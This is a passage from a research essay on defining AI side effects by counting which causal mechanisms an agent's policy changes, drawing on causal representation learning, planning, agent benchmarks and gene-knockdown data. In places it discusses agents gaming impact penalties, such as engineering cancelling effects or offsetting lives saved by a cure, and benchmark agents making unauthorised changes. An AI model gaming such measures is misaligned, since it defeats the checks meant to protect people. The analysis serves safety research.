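In one of their examples, a child places a ball on a track. The ball rolls down, and sensors at the bottom measure its speed. An older child tends to place the ball higher, which changes the distribution of starting positions but not the relation between position and speed. Moving the sensors changes that relation but not the starting positions. To change the distribution of speeds while leaving $P(\text{position} \mid \text{speed})$ unchanged, someone would have to change both the child's habits and the sensors, and match the two changes exactly. Each simple action therefore changes only one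 factor of the causal factorisation, $P(\text{position})\,P(\text{speed} \mid \text{position})$.

The definition agrees with ordinary physics for the ball track, but it gives a stranger result for the paper's example of an urn with red and blue balls. A player may swap a ball of one color for the other, or add or remove red balls. A swap changes both counts, while adding or removing a red ball changes only the red count. No single move changes only the blue count. Under the definition, the number of blue balls therefore causes the number of red ones. If the player could add and remove blue balls instead of red ones, the causal direction would reverse, although the urn and the balls would be the same.

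Janzing and Garrido Mejia intend this mainly for abstract subjects such as economics, where nobody can inspect the mechanisms directly. But they also show how easily a choice of description can produce sparsity. They mention a trivial solution in which the only variables anyone can intervene on are the positions of the knobs on a machine, so turning a knob always changes exactly one variable. If a robot is described this way, each motor command changes one variable, whether or not there is a vase in the robot's path. Every action is then perfectly sparse, and the number of changed variables can't be used to detect whether the robot broke the vase.

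Once someone has fixed the variables, the hypothesis is a claim about the world, and data can count against it. If a learning method instead selects variables that make changes sparse, the hypothesis is a standard for choosing variables, and the sparsity of the result is not evidence that the world is sparse.

### The hypothesis in 2026

Recent work often states the hypothesis more strongly than the original. *Evolving Causal Regulatory Networks (ECR-Net)* (2026) says that real-world shifts typically affect only a few mechanisms, which omits the original's restriction to small shifts and changes "not all" mechanisms to "few".

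In *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains*, Garg, Stettler and colleagues (2026) build the hypothesis into a statistical model of opinion surveys. They use 85,851 responses to 37 questions from the World Values Survey and treat each country as an environment. Their model explains the answers with three latent variables, which they interpret as economic hardship, demographics and cultural conservatism. For each country, it estimates which of the three mechanisms differ from a shared baseline.

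The model includes the hypothesis as a prior, an assumption about what is likely before using any data. The chance that a given mechanism shifts in a new country follows a Beta(1, 9) distribution, whose average is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The graph contains every possible arrow among the three variables, so the assumption concerns only shifts.

Garg and colleagues found that this prior wasn't enough. No finite survey can distinguish a tiny shift from no shift, and the model tended to fit random variation with many weak, spurious shifts. They therefore required every shift to exceed a minimum size, and restated the hypothesis as "interventions with non-negligible effects are sparse". Such a threshold is harmless for recovering a causal graph, but in a measure of side effects it would mean deciding how large a change must be before it counts.

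Even with a prior expectation of one shift in ten, the survey showed only "mild sparsity", although many of the shifts were small. This is weak evidence about agents in either direction, because countries differ through centuries of history rather than a single action, and because with only three mechanisms, changing a few is not very different from changing all of them.

They also tested the assumption on simulated data with 12 environments and three latent variables, where nine environments had one shifted mechanism and three had none. The full model's error in identifying the shifts was 0.26, compared with 0.55 without the minimum size. But 0.26 is slightly worse than the 0.25 from guessing "no shift" every time, since only nine of the 36 possible shifts were real. The full model did recover the links between latent variables and answers more accurately than the versions without these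 constraints.

The version of the model that let every mechanism shift in every environment predicted the data best, even though the simulated world was sparse. It scored −10.5, where higher is better, compared with −12.0 for the version without a minimum size and −13.3 for the full model.

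## Defining side effects by the mechanisms an agent changes

A definition based on mechanisms starts from a causal model with variables $X_1, \dots, X_n$, a goal $G$, a baseline, and the agent's policy $\pi$, which is the rule it uses to pick its actions. Write $P^0$ for probabilities under the baseline and $P^\pi$ for probabilities when the agent follows $\pi$. The set of mechanisms the agent changes is then

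$$C(\pi) = \{\, i : P^\pi(X_i \mid \mathbf{PA}_i) \neq P^0(X_i \mid \mathbf{PA}_i) \,\}.$$

A mechanism is in this set if it differs from the baseline at any time between the start of the task and an agreed end point.

Perry and colleagues use the same kind of set to describe how two environments differ, so our policies correspond to their environments. Their Mechanism Shift Score counts how many of the conditional distributions implied by a candidate causal graph change between each pair of environments, then adds up the counts. They prove that no graph scores lower than the true one. They use the score to compare graphs and find the right one, whereas we would keep the graph fixed and compare policies to measure side effects.

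The next step is to find the fewest mechanisms that any successful policy changes, and to subtract that number:

$$k^*(G) = \min_{\pi \text{ achieves } G} |C(\pi)|, \qquad \text{excess}(\pi) = |C(\pi)| - k^*(G).$$

If a policy achieves $G$ while changing only $k^*(G)$ mechanisms, the set of mechanisms it changes is a smallest sufficient set, $S$. The agent's side effects are the changes outside such a set, $C(\pi) \setminus S$.

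### The vase room

The model of the room has three variables: the robot's position, the vase's position, and whether the vase is intact. The vase stays on its stand unless something outside the model moves it, and it breaks if it leaves the stand. In the baseline, the robot doesn't move.

On the straight path, the robot changes its own position and overrides the rule that keeps the vase in place. The vase then breaks by its usual rule, so $C(\pi)$ contains two mechanisms. On the detour, $C(\pi)$ contains only the mechanism for the robot's position. The robot can't cross the room without changing its position, so $k^*(G) = 1$. The straight path therefore has an excess of one, and the side effect is the change to the vase's position.

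As with the earlier penalties, the result depends on how much delay the goal allows. If the detour takes twelve seconds and $G$ is "reach the far side within ten seconds", only the straight path achieves $G$, so $k^*(G)$ rises to 2 and the excess falls to zero. A usable goal must therefore include a deadline and a required chance of success.

The definition also ignores how much a mechanism changes. If the vase stands in the only doorway, any robot that gets through has to move it. The excess is then zero whether the robot sets the vase down gently on the other side or throws it out of the window. But an agent can't lower its excess by undoing its work. The agent that put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt to reduce its penalty would not reduce it under this definition, because the vase's mechanism would already be in the set.

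### Earlier ways of counting unnecessary changes

Other researchers have counted unnecessary changes, but not changes to mechanisms. The closest precedent comes from planning, in which an AI program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) describes the world with fluents, statements such as "the vase is broken" that can be true or false. A fluent side effect is a fluent whose truth value the plan changes even though the change isn't part of the goal. A plan is fluent-preserving if no other plan for the same goal has fewer of these side effects.

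To find plans that minimise side effects, they translate the problem into one in which actions have costs, then use a planner to search for the plan with the lowest total cost. A program can therefore compute something like $k^*(G)$, at least in a small world already described in symbols.

Klassen and colleagues compare the final state with the initial one, so lifting a vase and putting it back has no side effect on the vase. They also count changes that the agent can't avoid. Every plan for making an omelette has broken eggs as a fluent side effect, because the goal mentions only the omelette. Under the mechanism definition, breaking the eggs is never a side effect, because it belongs to every smallest sufficient set.

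They note that people usually design planning problems by hand for one task, often without the symbols needed to represent a side effect. They suggest that descriptions learned from data may be richer. Causal representation learning is one possible way to learn them.

The wiki article *low impact* describes an informal version of the idea, in which an AI tries to affect as few things as possible beyond the minimum its task requires. It then raises several objections. In one, the AI's task is to paint all cars pink. People will notice that their cars are pink, which is fine, but it is not fine if the paint consists of tiny machines that keep copying themselves. Both are further consequences of the finished task, and the problem is how to separate them without judging which is bad. Subtracting the minimum helps somewhat, because people will notice pink cars however the AI paints them, but the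 AI can paint them without using machines that copy themselves.

Recent benchmarks for software agents already compute an excess, meaning the changes that fall outside a reference set, but people write that set by hand. The measure of collateral damage in *Task Success Is Not Enough* has the same form as $C(\pi) \setminus S$, with the authorised changes in place of $S$. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) stores the state of several simulated apps as a nested list of entries. It divides the number of entries that the agent changed but should have left alone by the number that the task required it to change. *Agent-Diff* (2026) similarly requires every database change either to match a stated requirement or to fall in a field that the test explicitly ignores, such as a timestamp.

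Replacing the handwritten list with a computed minimum would save a lot of work, but it can change what counts as a side effect. Suppose a user asks an agent to free disk space. The agent could delete 200 temporary files or one large folder of family photographs. The folder is the smallest sufficient set, so deleting it has an excess of zero. A person writing a list of authorised changes would have left the folder off.

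### Counting variables instead of mechanisms

A blackout is more than the flip of a switch, so one might want to count everything that ends up different. On this second reading of the definition, we count the variables whose own distribution changes:

$$D(\pi) = \{\, i : P^\pi(X_i) \neq P^0(X_i) \,\}.$$

The minimum and the excess work as before, with $D$ in place of $C$. Call $|C(\pi)|$ the mechanism count and $|D(\pi)|$ the variable count.

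The affected variables always lie among those whose mechanisms change and their descendants. A lemma from Perry and colleagues implies that all of these are affected:

$$D(\pi) = C(\pi) \cup \text{descendants}(C(\pi)).$$

In the vase room, the straight path now changes three variables because the broken vase counts separately. The detour still changes one, so the excess is two.

The lemma assumes faithfulness, which rules out influences that cancel exactly. If someone opens a window and turns up the heating by just the right amount, the room's temperature keeps its old distribution although it is a descendant of both changes. Such coincidences are rare in nature, so the assumption is usually reasonable. It is much less safe when an agent loses points for each variable in $D(\pi)$, because the agent then has a reason to produce cancellations. The *low impact* article also describes an AI that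 offsets the lives saved by a cancer cure. If the model contained only a few national statistics, such as the yearly number of deaths, this policy might have the lowest variable count and so set the minimum, in which case a cure without the offsetting would have an excess.

The two counts can also disagree about which of two acts has the larger effect. Suppose a flat has three cups on a table and a main switch that feeds a running freezer, lamp, router and heater. The agent's task requires it to touch none of these.

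| Act | Mechanism count | Variable count |
|---|---|---|
| Turning off the main switch | 1 | 5 |
| Moving three cups | 3 | 3 |

Turning off the switch changes one mechanism, because each appliance still follows its usual rule of running when it has power. But it changes five variables, the switch and the four appliances. Moving the cups changes three mechanisms, one for each cup, and affects nothing else. Moving the cups is therefore the larger side effect by the mechanism count and the smaller one by the variable count, so an agent that had to do one or the other would turn off the switch if it used the mechanism count and move the cups if it used the variable count.

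Most people with food in the freezer would prefer the variable count here. But that count depends on how finely the model divides up the things downstream. If the model had a separate variable for each of ten items in the freezer, turning off the switch would score 15. Moving the cups would score 1 on either count if the model treated them as a single tea set.

Comparing distributions has its own history in research on side effects. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, subtract a weighted penalty for impact, $R$, from the score for an AI's task. To measure impact, they propose describing the world with millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Let $X$ be the event that the AI was switched on and $V_w$ a particular combination of values for all these quantities.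 Then

$$R = \max_w |P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)|.$$

This penalty is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any one combination. Like $D(\pi)$, it compares whole distributions with and without the agent, but it isn't a count. Armstrong and Levinstein say that the quantities need to be chosen carefully.

Both that penalty and the variable count have trouble with very small effects. The *low impact* article points out that even twitching a thumb exerts a tiny gravitational pull on atoms on the far side of the galaxy. If every difference counts, then every action affects every variable, so all actions get the same penalty and the penalty no longer influences what the agent does. The mechanism count handles long chains of consequences better because it stops at the first link, but it would still include the thumb's direct pull on everything else.

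Both counts also need a minimum size for a change, because random variation alone can look like a difference. Garg and colleagues set a minimum like this for shifts between countries. In the SafeLife test environment, which contains random patterns, Wainwright and Eckersley compared 1,000 states sampled from a run with the agent to 1,000 from a run without it. Even when they compared two runs without the agent, the measured difference was about 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells.

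### When there are several smallest sets

Suppose a robot has to leave a room with two closed doors. It can open either one, so there are two smallest sufficient sets, each containing the robot's position and one door. A robot that opens only the left door has an excess of zero. But if we chose the set with the right door as $S$, the left door would count as a side effect.

The number of side effects and the excess are related by

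$$|C(\pi) \setminus S| = \text{excess}(\pi) + |S \setminus C(\pi)|.$$

An agent's excess is the number of mechanisms it changes minus the size of the smallest sufficient set, $S$. This equals the number of changes outside $S$ only if the agent made every change in $S$. Suppose a robot has to reach a high shelf and can either move a ladder or stack three boxes. $S$ contains the robot's position and the ladder. A robot that stacks the boxes changes four mechanisms, its position and the three boxes, so its excess is two, but three of its changes are outside $S$.

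A natural repair is to choose the smallest set that overlaps most with what the agent did. This gives the right answer for the robot that opened one door, but it doesn't help if the robot opens both. The excess is still one, but either door could be the unnecessary one, so the definition doesn't determine which was the side effect. If the cat escaped through the right-hand door, most people would call opening that door the side effect, based on their knowledge of what matters.

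Benchmark designers avoid this problem in how they write their tasks. Li and colleagues gave each of their 47 tasks a single correct outcome. *Task Success Is Not Enough* includes requests that fit more than one target, such as forwarding an email from Alice when two of her messages have the same subject. Neither choice is authorised, so any change the agent makes before asking counts as damage. The agents made such a change in 38.8% of runs on ambiguous tasks. Asking works when the user cares which target the agent picks, but a robot would be of little use if it kept asking about choices the user doesn't care about, such as which door to use each time it leaves a room.

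### Where the model ends

The definition gave the right answer in the vase room because the robot's push came from outside the model and overrode the vase's rule for staying in place. Now suppose a more complete model includes an arrow from the robot's position to the vase's position, with the rule that the vase falls if the robot drives into it and otherwise stays put. This rule holds on both paths, so the straight path, like the detour, changes only the mechanism for the robot's position, and the excess is zero.

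Adding the agent's action as a variable makes things worse. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of such a model, in which a mouse decides whether to go left or right across ice in search of cheese. The model has variables for the mouse's decision, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each variable has a companion that represents its mechanism, and the companion of the decision is the mouse's decision rule. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) adds companions to a game in the same way.

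If we model the robot like this, its policy is the mechanism of its decision variable. Every policy that differs from the baseline then changes exactly one mechanism, the decision rule. The robot's position follows from its decision, and the vase's position follows from the robot's. Breaking the vase changes the vase's state but none of the room's mechanisms. A robot that smashed everything in the room would still have a mechanism count of one and an excess of zero.

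The variable count avoids this problem because the vase's distribution differs between the two paths no matter where the robot's push comes from. But it also includes every downstream consequence, which creates other difficulties.

Researchers also differ on how long a change must last to count as a change of mechanism. For Schölkopf and colleagues, even altering a noise term counts as an intervention. Kenton and colleagues use repeated trials to distinguish changing a mechanism, which affects all the trials, from intervening on an ordinary variable, which changes its value in one trial and leaves the mechanism alone. By that standard, loosening a shelf so that vases keep sliding off changes a mechanism, but knocking over a vase once does not.

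Data can't determine where the boundary between a system and its context should be. *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (2016) deliberately moves it, adding variables for the surroundings to a model of the system so that data from many contexts can be analysed as data from a single larger system. In the larger model, a difference between two contexts is a difference in the value of a variable, not a change of mechanism. According to *Test-Time Learning of Causal Structure from Interventional Data* (2026), people typically separate a system from its context using the background knowledge that nothing in the system causes anything in the context. The actions of a robot with a camera don't meet this condition, because the position of the vase influences them. The robot's policy could still serve as context if someone fixed it before the task began.

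Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, compared the two ways of representing actions in simulated worlds with 10 or 20 variables. In one model, an action replaces the mechanism of the variable it sets, while in the others it is an ordinary input. Madapathi points out that an input-based model can learn the correct effects of actions from enough data if the agent sees the full state and nothing hidden influences both its action and the outcome. Two models can therefore make the same predictions but give different mechanism counts.

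The choice mattered in practice when data were limited. Madapathi gave the input-based models a wrapper that overwrites whichever variable an action sets. In the 10-variable worlds, this reduced one model's score for unsafe choices from 0.49 to 0.38, where 0 matches a planner that has the true causal model and 1 matches a planner that assumes nothing will change. But both the wrapper and the mechanism count require information about which variables each action sets.

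The obvious boundary for a robot is the surface of its body, so any change it makes by touch counts as direct. People with very different values could agree on that. A software agent's boundary is harder to place, because the agent could end at the text it produces, the commands it runs or the accounts it controls. If the agent emails a colleague who then deletes a file, the deletion is a direct change only if the colleague falls inside the agent's boundary.

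Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes insuring individual actions and therefore has to specify which ones have side effects. An action qualifies if, compared with doing nothing, it changes a part of the outside world named in the contract, such as a financial ledger or a production system, and the agent cannot reverse the change freely and immediately. This definition is causal, but its clear boundary comes from people specifying in advance which parts of the world count.

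### The argument in five premises

The claim that learned mechanisms can supply a value-free definition of side effects rests on five premises.

| Premise | Section with the evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Actions, and the tasks people set, change few mechanisms. | When actions change many mechanisms at once |
| 2. A machine can recover the mechanisms from data. | Which mechanisms can be identified from data |
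| 3. Recovering them requires no value judgement. | How the choice of variables enters the definition |
| 4. The recovered mechanisms stay correct in new settings. | Experiments on recovering and transferring mechanisms |
| 5. The excess changes are the effects people mean by side effects. | Whether excess changes are the effects people mean |

If actions usually change most mechanisms, a careful robot might change 97 out of 100 and a careless one 98. The excess would still be one, but a single error in detecting changes could hide it. Tasks that require many changes cause a different problem. Renovating a house alters almost everything in it, so the smallest sufficient set is large. There may be thousands of such sets, and one can include a good deal of damage. Many learning methods also rely on sparse changes, so the mechanisms themselves are harder to recover when changes are not sparse.

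If data don't determine the mechanisms, $C(\pi)$ has no definite value. Two learned models could fit the same images equally well but divide the room into different variables, and so give different counts. People could still write the variables by hand, as in the benchmarks and the work of Klassen and colleagues. The definition would then still work in office software, but a robot couldn't apply it to a room it knows only through a camera.

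If recovering the mechanisms requires a value judgement, the definition isn't value-free, though it may still identify side effects well. For example, someone who cares about a vase's colour and someone who doesn't might give the method different variables and so get different side effects for the same robot.

A general definition of side effects is useful because it could cover effects nobody foresaw, but it can't be trusted to do so if the mechanisms don't carry over to new settings. The *low impact* article describes how this problem might arise as an AI becomes more capable. Early in training, the AI's causal model might be small, with few arrows, so most actions would appear to leave most things unchanged. A later, more accurate model might connect every action to everything. The penalty would then be the same for all actions, and an agent that had behaved carefully in training would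 have no reason to continue.

If the excess changes aren't what people mean by side effects, the first four premises could all be true and nobody would have much reason to care about the resulting number, even though it is objective. Klassen and colleagues recognized this problem in their own count of fluents, which treats harmful and harmless changes alike, and went on to measure how a plan affects other agents' ability to reach their goals. A designer could bring the excess closer to what people mean by side effects by choosing variables that track what people care about, as Krakovna suggested, but that would undermine the third premise to support the fifth.

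## When actions change many mechanisms at once

Perry and colleagues pointed out that sparse differences between environments can add up. The first premise has the same problem because it covers whole tasks as well as single actions. For example, suppose ten flats have the same ten appliances, and only one appliance is faulty in each flat, a different one each time. Any two flats differ in only two of the ten mechanisms, but no mechanism is the same in all ten flats.

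This matters for learning causal graphs, because a method that pools the data from all the flats looks for factors that stay fixed and finds none. The Mechanism Shift Score avoids this by working in pairs. For a candidate graph $G$, it is

$$\text{MSS}(G) = \sum_{e < e'} \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}\left[P^{e}(X_j \mid \mathbf{PA}_j^G) \neq P^{e'}(X_j \mid \mathbf{PA}_j^G)\right],$$

where $e$ and $e'$ are two environments and each bracket counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is not. Ten flats make 45 pairs with two differences each, so the true graph scores 90 out of a possible 450. In simulations with six variables and error-free tests for changes, the score recovered the whole graph once there were enough environments. The pooled method learned nothing from the differences between them.

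The pairwise method doesn't need changes to be especially sparse. Suppose each mechanism has probability $\rho$ of differing between two environments. Perry and colleagues' upper bound on the chance of failing to identify the true graph is then multiplied by $1 - \rho(1-\rho)$ with each separate pair of environments. Reducing the bound a hundredfold takes about 16 pairs if $\rho$ is 0.5 and about 463 if $\rho$ is 0.99.

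A measure of side effects can't use the same method so easily, because the set $C(\pi)$ pools every step of the task. Adding up the changes step by step would avoid the pooling, but an agent that moved one cup back and forth 500 times would then score 500. Summing would also require a new baseline at every step, which is what gave the agent no reason to close the front door.

### Suppressing one gene

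Biology is a good place to test the premise because researchers can intervene on thousands of genes separately. A cell copies its active genes into RNA, so the amount of RNA from each gene shows how active that gene is. In a Perturb-seq experiment, researchers alter different genes in different cells, then identify which gene they altered in each cell and measure how active the other genes are.

Lopez, Tagasovska and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling*, built the sparsity hypothesis into a model of such data. Each latent variable $z_i$ stands for the activity of a biological process. An intervention $a$ targets it with a probability drawn from a Beta(1, $K$) distribution, where $K$ is the number of interventions. With 100 interventions, the average probability is about 1%. Then

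$$z_i \mid a \sim \begin{cases} \text{Normal}(\mu_i^a, 1) & \text{if } a \text{ targets } z_i, \\ \text{Normal}(0, 1) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A neural network turns the latent variables into expected gene activity, and a further step adds the noise typical of RNA counts.

On simulated cells with 15 latent variables and sparse interventions, the sparse model's variables had an average correlation of 0.88 with the true ones, compared with 0.46 for a standard model without the sparsity assumption. The sparse model was less good at identifying each intervention's targets. It found 47% of the true targets, and 54% of its predicted targets were correct.

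Lopez and colleagues then used data on about 96,000 leukaemia cells in which experimenters had altered one or two of 112 genes. They held out the 30 interventions with the strongest effects and measured how badly each model predicted the resulting cells, so lower scores are better. The sparse model scored 775.1, and a dense model, which lets every intervention shift every latent variable, scored 777.8. On new cells with interventions the models had already seen, the dense model did slightly better, at 715.1 against 716.1. In a second dataset, they held out each of eight biological pathways in turn, and the sparse model predicted best for six of them.

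The sparse assumption seems to help a little in predicting the effects of unfamiliar interventions. This doesn't show how many processes an intervention really changes, because the model is biased toward few changes from the start. Even with this bias, Lopez and colleagues found that each intervention affected several latent variables.

In *Mapping information-rich genotype-phenotype landscapes with genome-scale Perturb-seq* (2022), Replogle, Saunders and colleagues used CRISPR interference, which suppresses, or knocks down, a chosen gene without cutting the DNA, on nearly every active gene in a line of leukaemia cells. Eight days later, 30.5% of 9,608 knockdowns had changed the activity of more than ten genes, compared with 2.1% of controls. Among genes that the cells need to grow, 86.6% of knockdowns caused a detectable response.

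Most knockdowns thus had few visible effects, but some had a great many. *Gene regulatory network structure informs the distribution of perturbation effects* (Aguirre, Spence and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 5,247 of the knockdowns and found 865,719 effects of one gene on another. On average, each knockdown affected about 165 genes, or 3.1% of those it could have affected.

The number varies a lot between experiments. In human immune cells, *Genome-scale mapping of variant, enhancer and gene function* found 96,762 changes in gene activity across 7,300 knockdowns, or about 13 per knockdown, which is 0.17% of the 8,001 genes examined. The two experiments used different cells and statistical tests, and the knockdowns in the immune cells were weaker. Both figures may be too low, since *Transcriptome-wide analysis of differential expression in perturbation atlases* reports that standard analyses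 of several large Perturb-seq datasets miss many real effects.

### Direct targets and later responses

A gene that responds eight days after a knockdown may have been affected only indirectly, through other genes. Brown, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale causal discovery using interventional data sheds light on the regulatory network*, tried to separate direct from indirect effects for 788 of the essential genes. They first estimated the total effect of each gene on every other and found 131,155 significant effects, about 166 per gene. They then looked for a network of direct effects that could account for these totals. The network they found had 10,423 direct effects, about 13 per gene.

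On this estimate, roughly 92% of the effects could be indirect. The effects also spread along many routes at once. For a typical pair of genes, the shortest path accounted for only 11% of the total effect. In simulated networks, Aguirre and colleagues found that 98.5% of effects above a small threshold passed through at least one other gene.

The count of 13 arrows depends partly on the method, which penalises arrows and so favours sparse networks. Brown and colleagues also warn that suppressing a gene may alter the cell's state and thereby the network's structure. The knockdown would then have changed other genes' mechanisms as well as their activity, and the mechanism count would have to include those changed mechanisms. Lopez and colleagues raise a related concern about feedback between pathways, which has hours or days to act before anyone measures the cells.

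If the network stays the same, a knockdown has a mechanism count of one and, in the leukaemia data, a variable count of about 166. This supports the first premise for the mechanism count, but only for a tool that biologists developed specifically to suppress one gene. Even with that tool, Replogle and colleagues found that about 7.5% of their interventions also suppressed a neighbouring gene.

### Actions with several targets

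Drugs are closer to ordinary actions, because people choose them for what they achieve, not for how few mechanisms they change. Lopez and colleagues note that a small molecule may interfere with "one or several biochemical reactions". Aspirin, for example, blocks two related enzymes, one involved mainly in pain and inflammation and the other in blood clotting, so a patient who takes it for pain also gets its effect on clotting.

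If aspirin is the only painkiller available, both enzymes belong to the smallest sufficient set for relieving a headache, so aspirin has an excess of zero. If a chemist then develops a drug that blocks only the first enzyme, aspirin's excess rises to one, although aspirin's effects haven't changed. The excess therefore depends on which tools exist. That fits the idea of an unnecessary change, but it means the definition will overlook much of the damage done by an agent that has only imprecise tools.

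When an action has several targets, it can also be hard to identify them. *Predicting perturbation targets* (2024) tries to infer the targets of genetic and chemical interventions from the cells' responses, and reports that its model was the only one tested that consistently ranked the true targets above chance.

Much of the theory avoids this difficulty by assumption. In *Implicit Causal Representation Learning via Switchable Mechanisms*, Shirahmad Gale Bagi, Gharaee and colleagues (2024) assume for their proof that every intervention targets exactly one variable and that the learner knows which one. Their real-world datasets didn't include the targets, so they had to hypothesise both the variables and the targets.

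### Shifts between real datasets

Researchers have occasionally counted how many mechanisms differ between real datasets. Perry and colleagues applied their score to measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells under nine experimental conditions. In the best-scoring graph, an average of about 8.9 of the 11 mechanisms differed between pairs of conditions. They call this "relatively high" but note that it satisfies their assumption that not every mechanism changes. The true number may be lower, because protein networks contain feedback loops, which the method doesn't allow for and which can cause it to detect changes that didn't happen.

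Chen, Bello and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying General Mechanism Shifts in Linear Causal Representations*, analyzed answers to a 50-question personality test from 19,719 people. They assumed five latent variables, one for each of the "Big Five" personality traits, and scored each from 0 to 1 for how much its mechanism differed between two groups. With a threshold of 0.5, the mechanisms for neuroticism and extraversion counted as different between men and women, and none counted as different between the United States and the United Kingdom.

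The result for the two countries depends on the threshold. The same researchers used 0.2 in simulations with ten or fewer latent variables, but raised it for the real data to allow for estimation error. The two highest scores in the comparison of countries were 0.302 and 0.258, so a threshold of 0.2 would have given two shifts instead of none.

| Comparison | Mechanisms | Number that differ |
|---|---|---|
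| Immune cells, average pair of conditions | 11 | 8.9 |
| Men and women | 5 | 2 |
| United States and United Kingdom, threshold 0.5 | 5 | 0 |
| United States and United Kingdom, threshold 0.2 | 5 | 2 |

More than one mechanism differs in every row except the third. Three comparisons are far too few to estimate a general rate, and none involves an agent carrying out a task. But they show that "sparse" can describe anything from no change to changes in four-fifths of the mechanisms.

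Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024) argue in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* that many real shifts aren't sparse. One of their examples is replication studies, in which research teams follow the same protocol but each makes many small, unintended errors that affect every part of the data. To model this, they divide the range of possible outcomes into many narrow slices and multiply the probability of each slice by a random weight. Every conditional distribution then shifts a little, and there may be no description of the data in which anything stays fixed.

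Their model predicts that two datasets with related errors will depart from a third in correlated ways, whatever quantity one measures. In gene activity from 44 human tissues, they found such correlations between only some of the tissues. This is evidence that dense shifts are plausible, but it doesn't rule out a few changes in hidden variables that affect many genes. If dense shifts are common, two runs of the same careful detour would differ slightly in every mechanism, and the excess would depend almost entirely on the minimum size someone chose for a difference to count as a change.

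Statistical tests with low power can also make dense changes look sparse. In one of Perry and colleagues' simulations, both mechanisms in a two-variable model had shifted, so the direction of causation should not have been identifiable. The method identified it anyway because its tests missed one of the shifts.

### Long runs and many copies

Even if every step is sparse, the steps add up. Suppose a system has $n$ mechanisms and each step changes $k$ of them, chosen at random. After $T$ steps, the expected share that has changed at least once is

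$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)^{T}.$$

If each step changes 2 of 1,000 mechanisms, 500 steps change $1 - 0.998^{500} \approx 0.63$, or about 63% of them.

This matters more because, over a long run, the excess stops distinguishing careful agents from careless ones. Suppose a careful agent changes one mechanism at each step, the fewest its task allows, and a careless agent changes two.

| Steps | Changed by the careful agent | Changed by the careless agent |
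|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49 | 95 |
| 500 | 394 | 632 |
| 5,000 | 993 | 1,000 |

The careless agent's excess is about 240 after 500 steps but only about 7 after 5,000, even though it makes an unnecessary change at every step. The excess shrinks because the careful agent has also changed almost everything by then.

Real agents don't choose their actions at random. An agent that works all day in one mailbox may keep changing the same 20 mechanisms, in which case its count will never go above 20. The problem is worst for agents that work for a long time in many different places, such as a program that maintains a company's whole network. An agent that can command a thousand machines at once might run into it even in a short run.

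Copies of one policy raise a different problem, because they are likely to make the same changes everywhere. Suppose 10,000 offices run the same assistant, and each copy changes 2 of its office's 1,000 mechanisms. The share changed is 0.2%, both in each office and overall, whether or not the copies change the same two mechanisms. But if every copy disables the rule that makes backups, no office will have a backup to lend to another, whereas independent faults would have left most of the backups working.

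Changes that are negligible for each copy can also combine. If each of 10,000 purchasing agents raises demand for a part by 0.01% of its usual level, demand doubles. A minimum effect size that is sensible for one agent would exclude every agent's contribution, so none would count as having a side effect. To count the doubling as a side effect, someone would have to decide to treat the copies as a single agent.

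### Whether a better description makes the change sparse

A defender of the first premise can reply that a change that looks dense may be sparse when described with better variables. The 10,000 offices all run one program, so a model with a variable for the program's version would record an update as a single change. The biological work relies on the same idea when it summarises thousands of genes with a few latent processes. Perry and colleagues suggest that how many mechanisms shift depends on the model's level of detail. At the level of physical laws no mechanism ever shifts, while in a very simplified model all of them do because so many causes are missing. They conjecture that somewhere in between, only a few shifts are large enough to detect.

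The reply is reasonable as long as some result could count against it. It becomes unfalsifiable if its defenders look for new variables every time an action changes many mechanisms, since they can always find a description in which only one thing changed. To avoid this, researchers could choose the variables using one set of actions, then count how many mechanisms a different set of actions changes. They would also have to say beforehand what result would count as sparse, for example that nine out of ten new actions change less than 5% of the mechanisms.

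Lopez and colleagues' experiment is a partial check. They kept the trained model fixed when they tested it on new interventions, but they reported how well it predicted the cells, not how many latent variables the new interventions moved. Another check would be to collect more data, which makes the tests more powerful. The number of detected shifts should then level off if the change is really sparse, but keep rising if it is dense, as smaller shifts become detectable. Standard analyses miss many effects on individual genes, which suggests that the number would keep rising for genes, but nobody can infer from this what would happen with latent processes.

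In the equivalent experiment for a household robot, researchers would learn the variables from a month of recorded chores and then freeze them. The robot would then do new chores, once carefully and once clumsily. If the careful chores changed most of the mechanisms, the premise would fail for those variables. If the clumsy chores changed no more mechanisms than the careful ones, the variables would be useless for finding side effects, even if the changes were sparse.

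## Which mechanisms can be identified from data

A household robot can count changed mechanisms only if its recordings determine what the mechanisms are. Variables are identifiable if every model that perfectly fits the data has the same variables, apart from ambiguities we can state in advance, such as order and scale. Identifiability theorems usually assume unlimited data and perfect training, so they describe the best any method could do.

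Photographs alone are not enough. Suppose a camera takes pictures of a room in which a cup and a vase stand in different places each day. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be their positions, independent of each other and each with a standard normal distribution. Now define

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

These new variables are also independent with standard normal distributions, and we can calculate the old ones from them. A graphics program could take $u_1$ and $u_2$ as inputs, convert them to positions and draw the same pictures with the same frequencies. Moving only the cup changes one of the old variables but both of the new ones, so the act's mechanism count is one or two depending on the model. The same problem arises with other distributions, because we could transform each variable to make it normal and then do the same thing.

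### Images from before and after an action

Actions add information. In the work of Ahuja and colleagues, each scene $z$ comes with altered copies

$$\tilde z_k = z + \delta_k, \quad k = 1, \dots, m,$$

where $\delta_k$ is a fixed shift that the learner doesn't know, such as "ball 1 moves two centimetres to the right". The learner sees only the images $x$ and $\tilde x_k$. It looks for an encoder $f$ and guesses $\delta'_k$ that satisfy

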